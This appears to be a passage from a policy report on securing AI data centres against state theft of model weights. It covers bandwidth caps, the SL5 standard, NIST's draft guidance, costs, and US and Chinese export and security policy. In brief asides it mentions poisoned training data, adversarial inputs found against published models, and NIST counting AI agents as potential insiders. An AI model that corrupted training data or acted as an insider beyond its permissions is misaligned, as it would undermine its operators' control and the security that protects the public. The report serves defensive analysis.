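Controlling hardware from factory to rack makes it harder to plant altered parts. A buyer can keep a list of approved suppliers, X-ray a sample of components, and accept only built-in software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. But someone who alters a chip during manufacture may be able to bypass every other protection. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that buyers also have little bargaining power over the few companies that make AI hardware.

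### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are large and a model's answers are small, so a developer can make the outgoing connection too slow for a thief. The time needed to send a file is:

**Time = file size in bits ÷ link speed**

Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, or 1.12 × 10¹³ bits. The table shows how long it would take to send a file that size out of the data centre over a given link, and how much ordinary text the same link could carry at about four bytes per token.

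| Link speed | Time to send 1.4 terabytes | Text the link can carry in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 3 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 270 billion tokens |
| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 130 days | 2.7 billion tokens |

A thief who took the whole link for 130 days would block all the legitimate answers, which somebody would surely notice. Using a tenth of the link would be less obvious but would take three and a half years. In the earlier example of a thief eight months behind, even the 130-day delay would leave the stolen model with less than four months of its lead and cut the total benefit by nearly four-fifths.

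The limit on outgoing data has to be built into the hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. RAND's experts argued fiercely about whether this is practical, which depends on what the site does. At one megabit a second, a site could send each of 1,000 researchers 2.7 million tokens a day. A public service that sent 2,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million users would need about 74 megabits a second, enough to send out the model's weights in under two days. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

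Efficient models weaken this defence. A model with 500 billion parameters at 4 bits each could be copied out over the one-megabit link in 23 days. The limit does almost nothing to protect research secrets, because the plain text of 2,000 pages, about as much as Linwei Ding took from Google, would take less than a minute to send.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which the SL5 Task Force published in March as version 0.1, is the most detailed public plan for the top level. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers and government specialists. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

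It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, and access to networks that a state has built up over decades. It is intended mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet.

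This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and chipmakers have to include security features before they finalise the design. A large data centre takes around two years to build, so a site due to open at the end of 2028 would have to start construction around the end of 2026, with its shielding and security zones already in the plans.

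The standard adds requirements to 43 controls in ten families, nearly all of them from a general security catalogue that US agencies already use.

| Family | Controls | Examples of what SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people approve sensitive operations; incoming data waits for screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved programs run near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips prove their identity to one another |
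| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double-door entrances, no unescorted visitors |
| Programme management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five levels of vetting, with regular repeat checks |
| System acquisition | 5 | Security features written into chip contracts |
| Supply chain | 9 | Inspection of parts, checks on suppliers' suppliers |
| Communications protection | 11 | No outside connections, capped outgoing data |
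| System integrity | 5 | Chips reject unsigned software |

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a larger network that has no outside connection. Models are trained and answer questions inside an enclave, where nobody may write and run code interactively. Staff must test and sign each program before it enters. Researchers have more freedom in the larger network, where AI models can run experiments on confined machines without full human review of the code.

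The rooms follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with radio shielding, and there are no windows wherever safety codes allow. Wireless devices are forbidden. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. The racks holding the most sensitive systems must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

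Current chips do not meet the standard, which requires an AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory. The standard also requires chips to encrypt the data they send one another. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

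Other problems have no agreed solution. Private companies cannot check applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and privacy laws in US states such as California may limit monitoring. Training data has to come in from outside, but nobody can reliably detect text or images that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The draft also lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings, which may reassure outsiders less than a government inspection.

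The rule that most affects training is that each enclave must fit in one facility. Two enclaves may not connect over a network, and any transfer too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Developers that train one model across several sites normally exchange updates between them continuously. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some later stages of training might work with a daily delivery of disks, but call the idea speculative.

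### A site that only runs finished models

A data centre that only runs trained models can operate under much tighter restrictions than one used for research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for purpose-built SL5 sites of this kind. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

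Such proofs become practical when a system is small. An ordinary server has millions of lines of code for features that a customer may never use, and each feature is a possible way in for an attacker. RAND would instead include only the functions the site needs and check the critical ones down to the circuits. A proof covers only what its designers have modelled, so the site would still need guards and trustworthy suppliers.

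RAND argues that developers can build these sites today with proven technology. In 2024 it said that SL5 was not yet achievable, but the new claim is narrower. It covers sites that run fixed software with few connections, which avoid many of the problems of a commercial service. Those restrictions also make the sites unsuitable for most customers, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim has not yet been tested in a real building, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

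### NIST's draft and its gaps

Most data centres need a more modest standard, and until recently none existed for AI. FAI compared widely used security standards with the needs of a training site and found that they were built around inspecting data as it enters and leaves a building. In a training cluster, most data moves between chips inside the building, too fast for the usual inspection tools. The standards also contain too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model.

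In July, NIST, the American standards agency, published its own draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It starts from NIST's existing guidance for scientific supercomputers, divides an AI data centre into four zones (computing, storage, user access and management), and looks for dangers that the older guidance does not fully cover.

The access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it takes questions from the public and imports outside data. In the computing zone, customers who share a chip may be able to read one another's leftover data. The management zone is connected to the management controller on every server, and malicious code planted in a controller can survive even when the server's operating system is reinstalled. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders because they act on their own inside the system.

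The draft recommends recording questions and answers, checking every request even if it comes from inside the network, using confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve a model before it goes into service. It also recommends repeating only the lost part of a training step after a fault, instead of returning the whole run to a checkpoint. These measures are sensible, but the draft sets no levels and names no class of attacker that a compliant site should be able to stop, so an operator could follow all of it and still not know whether it had reached SL2 or SL4.

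The draft also leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, staff, and much of the supply chain to a related project. This is a large omission because a failure in power or cooling can easily stop a site. The SL5 standard has a similar gap, since its first version has no rules for backup generators or spare chillers. Disconnecting a network from the internet does not protect the transformer outside. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says parts of it may end up in government contracts.

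### What security costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Stargate complex in Abilene costs $32 billion to build and equip. The industry as a whole could probably afford the SL5 sites, but a company that paid for them alone would have less to spend on chips than its competitors. Companies also bear only part of the harm from theft or sabotage, so they have reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Nevo therefore proposes that the government own the sites and run them in partnership with companies.

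Slower research may be a bigger drawback. Thiergart thinks that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow AI companies too much. Many of their technical staff are not American citizens, and government clearances take too long for an industry that hires quickly. Engineers are also unwilling to move to remote data centres in the desert. If security measures slowed research by 10 per cent (an invented figure), a developer would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, about a sixth of the average seven-month American lead.

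Responding to a suspected intrusion is expensive even if it is a false alarm. Taking 100,000 H100s out of service for a day costs $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company under pressure to finish a training run will be tempted to keep the machines running while it investigates, which gives a real intruder more time.

Users would also notice the difference, because a site with a capped connection might have to summarise long answers or withhold images, and new features would arrive slowly. Under RAND's SL5 measures, security takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, if a fault stopped a model in the isolated network, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the cause.

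Adding protection later often costs more than building it in, and IAPS warns that some features have to be there from the start. An operator can change passwords and software in a finished building, but shielding a hall or replacing hundreds of thousands of chips may mean shutting the site down. Companies are therefore making some of their security decisions for the late 2020s now, while they rush to open sites.

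### Could anyone train a frontier model at SL5?

Many of these burdens fall hardest on training. Researchers watch a run, find a problem, change the code and try again, perhaps several times a day. Testing and signing every change would slow that cycle, and the largest runs may need more chips than one facility can hold. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could even keep answering users' questions at SL5. On this view, a company that adopted all the measures would fall so far behind its rivals that its model would not be worth stealing.

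Nevo replies that companies and governments can prepare SL5 without using it yet. They could develop the chips, vetting procedures and buildings now, test them at small sites that run finished models, and move a model there only if it became important enough to national security. Preparing would not in itself slow research. The SL5 standard also allows fast experiments outside the enclaves. A developer whose AI systems did most of the research would also need fewer people near the weights.

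The reply is convincing for running a finished model but weaker for training one. A small secure site cannot hold a frontier training run, and protecting the weights afterwards would not help if a spy had already copied them during training. Switching on SL5 would also take six months, nearly as long as the average American lead, so a developer that waited until it had a dangerous model would leave it exposed for most of its useful life. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, which is also the earliest the task force hopes to make SL5 possible.

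SL4 is a more realistic aim for training in the meantime. RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to withstand the handful of operations that a state puts above all others. A state that wanted the weights badly enough could still steal them from a developer at SL4, but it would have to use some of its best people and most valuable software flaws.

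## What have Washington and Beijing done to protect their infrastructure?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly required AI developers to build data centres that could keep out a hostile state. Most of Washington's binding rules control where American chips go. Beijing has general cybersecurity laws that cover data centres. It has also reportedly ordered state-funded sites to use Chinese chips and discouraged AI researchers from visiting the United States. Many of the best-known measures in both countries are still plans, guidance or bills.

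### American plans and American law

*America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, calls for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It asks NIST to write the standards for these centres with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). The plan does not bind companies, and the standards had not been published by June 2026, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). NIST published draft guidance for AI data centres a month later, but it is voluntary.

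US law leaves much of the security of AI data centres to their operators. Cloud companies that host federal agencies' AI must meet government rules on physical security, but these rules do not cover commercial AI data centres. No federal rule requires background checks on the people who work in them. Congress has ordered the Defense Department to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on its data systems and the infrastructure behind them.

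The Action Plan also aims to keep computing and communications equipment from foreign adversaries out of American AI infrastructure. But Reuters reported in February 2026 that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for data centres ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The American Security Project found that American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and, more recently, liquid-cooling equipment from China.

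*Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes some of the federal rules that apply to data centres. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments and some property deals near military sites. A Justice Department programme restricts China's access to certain sensitive data. For power, cooling and control equipment, WilmerHale advises developers to trace for themselves where each part and its software come from, and who services them.

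### Should AI become a critical sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency. AI data centres fall under several sectors, so no single agency is in charge when somebody attacks a data centre. The American Security Project wants the president to create a seventeenth sector for them. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* proposes a sector for the whole AI industry, including chipmakers and model developers.

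CISA has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. Its parts must serve a common function, their loss must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination must help fill it. ARI argues that AI passes all four. But in 2024 the White House rejected two other candidates, space and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space systems were already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. The same objection could apply to AI. ARI replies that AI faces unique dangers, such as stolen weights and poisoned training data, and that no agency has adequate authority over them.

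A new sector would bring joint planning and more sharing of threat information. ARI also expects it to bring AI companies under a 2022 law that requires critical companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The detailed reporting rules were still unfinished in June. A presidential memorandum would not be enough to create enforceable security standards, so ARI asks Congress to authorise them separately.

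### The November rule on rented chips

The most important new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated as:

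**TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number**

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as H100s. With 760 of them, the final run would have taken about five months instead of two. The 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used for Kimi K3 would be 26 times the threshold.

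The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several together if they are networked to work as one. The rule is likely to hinder training more than inference, the work of answering users. A large training run needs such links, so a developer would struggle to split it among small, unconnected sites, but a Chinese company could perhaps spread inference over many of them.

Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

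The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

The same rule repealed the only American export control specifically on model weights. The Biden administration introduced the control in January 2025 for closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The repeal matters less for theft than for legal exports, because a licence requirement restrains companies that want to send their weights abroad but does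 not stop thieves.

Washington has also loosened some controls. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access.

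Another gap concerned the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) describes doubts over whether Chinese AI firms had bought Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May stating that companies with Chinese parents need a licence wherever they are, and that this requirement predates the rule Washington had stopped enforcing.

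### Chip tracking and other bills

Congress is close to enacting three more chip controls: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The House's annual defence bill now contains all three, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped win lawmakers over.

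The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. When Congress moved to add the three measures to the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

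The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to show that chips have not been diverted, possibly through inspections, company declarations, or signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

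The act could be weak even if the technology works. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspection. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is sound, although the department could choose a stricter method or make its visits unannounced.

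Three proposals to regulate frontier AI are at an earlier stage. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might notice poor security, but the power to block models would protect model weights only if the regulator considered the risk of theft a danger.

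### China's security laws

China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires data centres to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats, as New America notes. Operators must grade their systems on a five-level scale by how much harm a failure would do, and systems at the higher levels need regular outside tests. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" must also check the backgrounds of people in key security posts, keep important data in China, and submit for review any purchases that could affect national security. Since November 2025 they have had to report serious incidents within an hour. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

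On paper, Beijing demands more of operators than Washington does, including staff checks that American law does not require. But Chinese regulators do not publish a list of critical operators, so outsiders cannot tell which AI data centres have these duties. Operators must also give technical help to the police and state security services, so the law does not protect a developer's secrets from the Chinese government.

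Companies do not always take even basic precautions. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The plan imposes no duties yet. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the standards could cover harmful answers, stolen model weights or both.

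### Foreign chips and travelling researchers

Beijing also worries about foreign parts. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the order covered the whole country.

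China announced an earlier restriction publicly in May 2023, when its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. The regulator cited "serious" security problems but published no technical evidence. As with the chips Nvidia designed for China, protecting security and supporting Chinese manufacturers are both reasons for the same policy. The drawback is that state-funded sites have to rely on slower chips that are in short supply.

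China's limits on travel by AI workers are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them to gain leverage over China. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company held their passports. Neither measure appears in a published law.

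### What China still has to guard

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so they need to keep them secret only between training and release. Publication also prevents sabotage from destroying a model, because people around the world have copies. An attack on the developer's data centre can still interrupt its service and delay its next model.

Much of what remains secret is in researchers' heads. That makes limits on travel easier to understand, although they also stop researchers from learning from colleagues abroad.

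Publishing weights creates a different problem for anyone who relies on the model. If a Chinese ministry or power company uses it, a foreign agency can download the same model and search for inputs that make it misbehave. The agency can test these inputs in private for as long as it likes before trying them on the real system. China therefore has to protect the systems built around its open models.

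### Beijing's accusations against Washington

China's most detailed recent accusation concerns the National Time Service Centre, which keeps the country's official time. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had begun spying on the centre's staff in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand. According to the ministry, the NSA then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and attacked its networks with 42 different tools in 2023 and 2024. China's national cyber emergency team published a technical analysis linking one of the tools to software that had leaked from the NSA years earlier.

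Chinese investigators used similar evidence in 2022, when they accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They counted 41 tools, 16 of which matched leaked NSA software, and said the intruders had worked American office hours. This evidence fits an American operation but does not prove one, because anyone could have used the leaked tools by then and a careful impostor could work American hours.

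Other accusations came with less evidence. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and energy, transport and water systems in the surrounding province. The police published little to show how they had identified the three. When an attack disrupted DeepSeek's service in January 2025, Chinese state media cited a security company that had traced password-guessing attempts to internet addresses in the United States. Attackers routinely work through hijacked computers in other countries, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible.

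China has also denied American findings. In 2024 its computer virus centre claimed that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon campaign to win money from Congress. That is hard to believe given what Chinese officials reportedly said in private about the intrusions and Taiwan.

The best public evidence that the United States has broken into a Chinese technology company is still the NSA's leaked documents about Huawei. They are more than a decade old, but they make it reasonable for Beijing to expect such attacks. China does not appear to have publicly alleged theft or sabotage inside an AI data centre.

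### Do the measures fit the threats?

| Threat | American measures | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | High-security standards planned; export control on weights repealed | General cybersecurity law; most leading developers publish their weights |
| Secrets leaking through staff | Trade-secret law; no federal vetting rule for AI sites | Checks for some posts; reported travel limits |
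| Tampered parts | Investment reviews; limits on Chinese equipment reportedly shelved | Purchase reviews; reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded sites |
| Attacks on power and cooling | Rules for utilities; no separate AI sector | General rules for critical infrastructure |
| Rival gaining chips | Export licences in force; tracking bill pending | Support for domestic chips |

Washington has done most about the last of these threats, but its chip controls are mainly meant to slow China down. They don't protect American electrical transformers or stop employees from copying files.

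Washington's restrictions probably do limit China's access to AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, and Moonshot dropped its Indonesian chip deal after Washington announced the remote-access rule.

Critics argue that export controls also push China to do more with fewer chips, make its own and smuggle the rest. The evidence is strongest for smuggling, which supplied about a third of China's AI compute by Epoch AI's central estimate. Even with the smuggled chips, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Without them, it would have about eleven times as much, ignoring where those chips would have gone instead.

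The claim about efficiency is weaker, because Kimi K3's reported gain was roughly in line with the worldwide trend. Chinese developers would have wanted to save compute even without a shortage, as American developers do, although the shortage may have made them try harder.

Beijing was also paying for a domestic chip industry long before the American controls of October 2022. The controls brought that industry more customers, because companies that could not rely on Nvidia had more reason to buy from Huawei. Beijing's own limits on foreign chips now add to that demand.

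Scarcity also makes stolen chip designs and efficiency methods more valuable to China, so Washington should expect tighter controls to bring more attempts at theft.

### Foreign influence and local votes

On 3 November 2026 American voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Some measures banned or paused construction, while others rejected zoning changes or only expressed opposition. Supporters of data centres have blamed foreign influence, citing a June report in which OpenAI linked Chinese influence campaigns to arguments against data centres.

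A link of that kind shows that somebody tried to exploit the issue. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET stress that it does not show that the campaigns changed anyone's vote, and no public evidence does. Showing an effect would require counting the voters who saw the messages and comparing them with similar voters who did not. Residents also had their own reasons to object, including electricity prices, water use, noise and public subsidies. A 40 to 1 result suggests that these concerns were widespread.

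Blaming China could also be bad for security. Residents who object to higher electricity bills are unlikely to change their minds if a company calls them victims of propaganda, and the company may ignore complaints it could have dealt with.

Hannas and Chang make a broader case against overreaction. They argue that spying, evading export controls, transferring technology illegally, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct can overlap but need different evidence and remedies. In their view, treating suspicion in one area as proof in another leads the government to act on the wrong problem. They also accept that doing too little could let sensitive technology leak.

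They also warn that heavy-handed measures could cost the United States some of the talent its lead depends on. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched against economic espionage in 2018, supports this concern. The department ended it in 2022 after several cases against academics had collapsed. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but even less widespread fear would hurt AI companies, which employ many foreign-born researchers.

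### The case that governments are too slow

ARI takes the opposite view and argues that the danger lies in delay, because each month the United States relies more on AI that it has not protected. The timetable supports this. A company that broke ground on a two-year data centre project when the Action Plan came out would have been nearly halfway through by June 2026, when the promised standards still did not exist. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman examined gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the Act's main requirement. At AISI's estimated pace, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would grow about sixfold in that year.

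China's position is not clearly better than that of the United States. Its general laws were in place earlier, but its standards for the life cycle of AI systems are still only planned, and nobody outside the government can check how well its largest AI sites follow the existing rules.

The American Security Project estimates that better cyber and physical defences for American AI data centres would cost $2 billion by 2030, about a sixteenth of the cost of the Stargate complex in Abilene. That could pay for basic protection at many sites, but Nevo expects sites built to resist the most capable states to cost tens of billions.

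The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Hannas and Chang mainly worry about blame and restrictions that the evidence doesn't yet support, while ARI and the American Security Project mostly want standards, reporting and backup capacity. A government can require a data centre to report intrusions or keep a spare transformer without accusing anyone, and these measures also help against storms and ordinary criminals. The arguments are harder to reconcile on staff vetting. Insiders account for most of the known thefts from AI companies, but checks that treat Chinese birth as evidence of disloyalty could drive away researchers and still miss an insider like the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, whom prosecutors have not publicly linked to any government.
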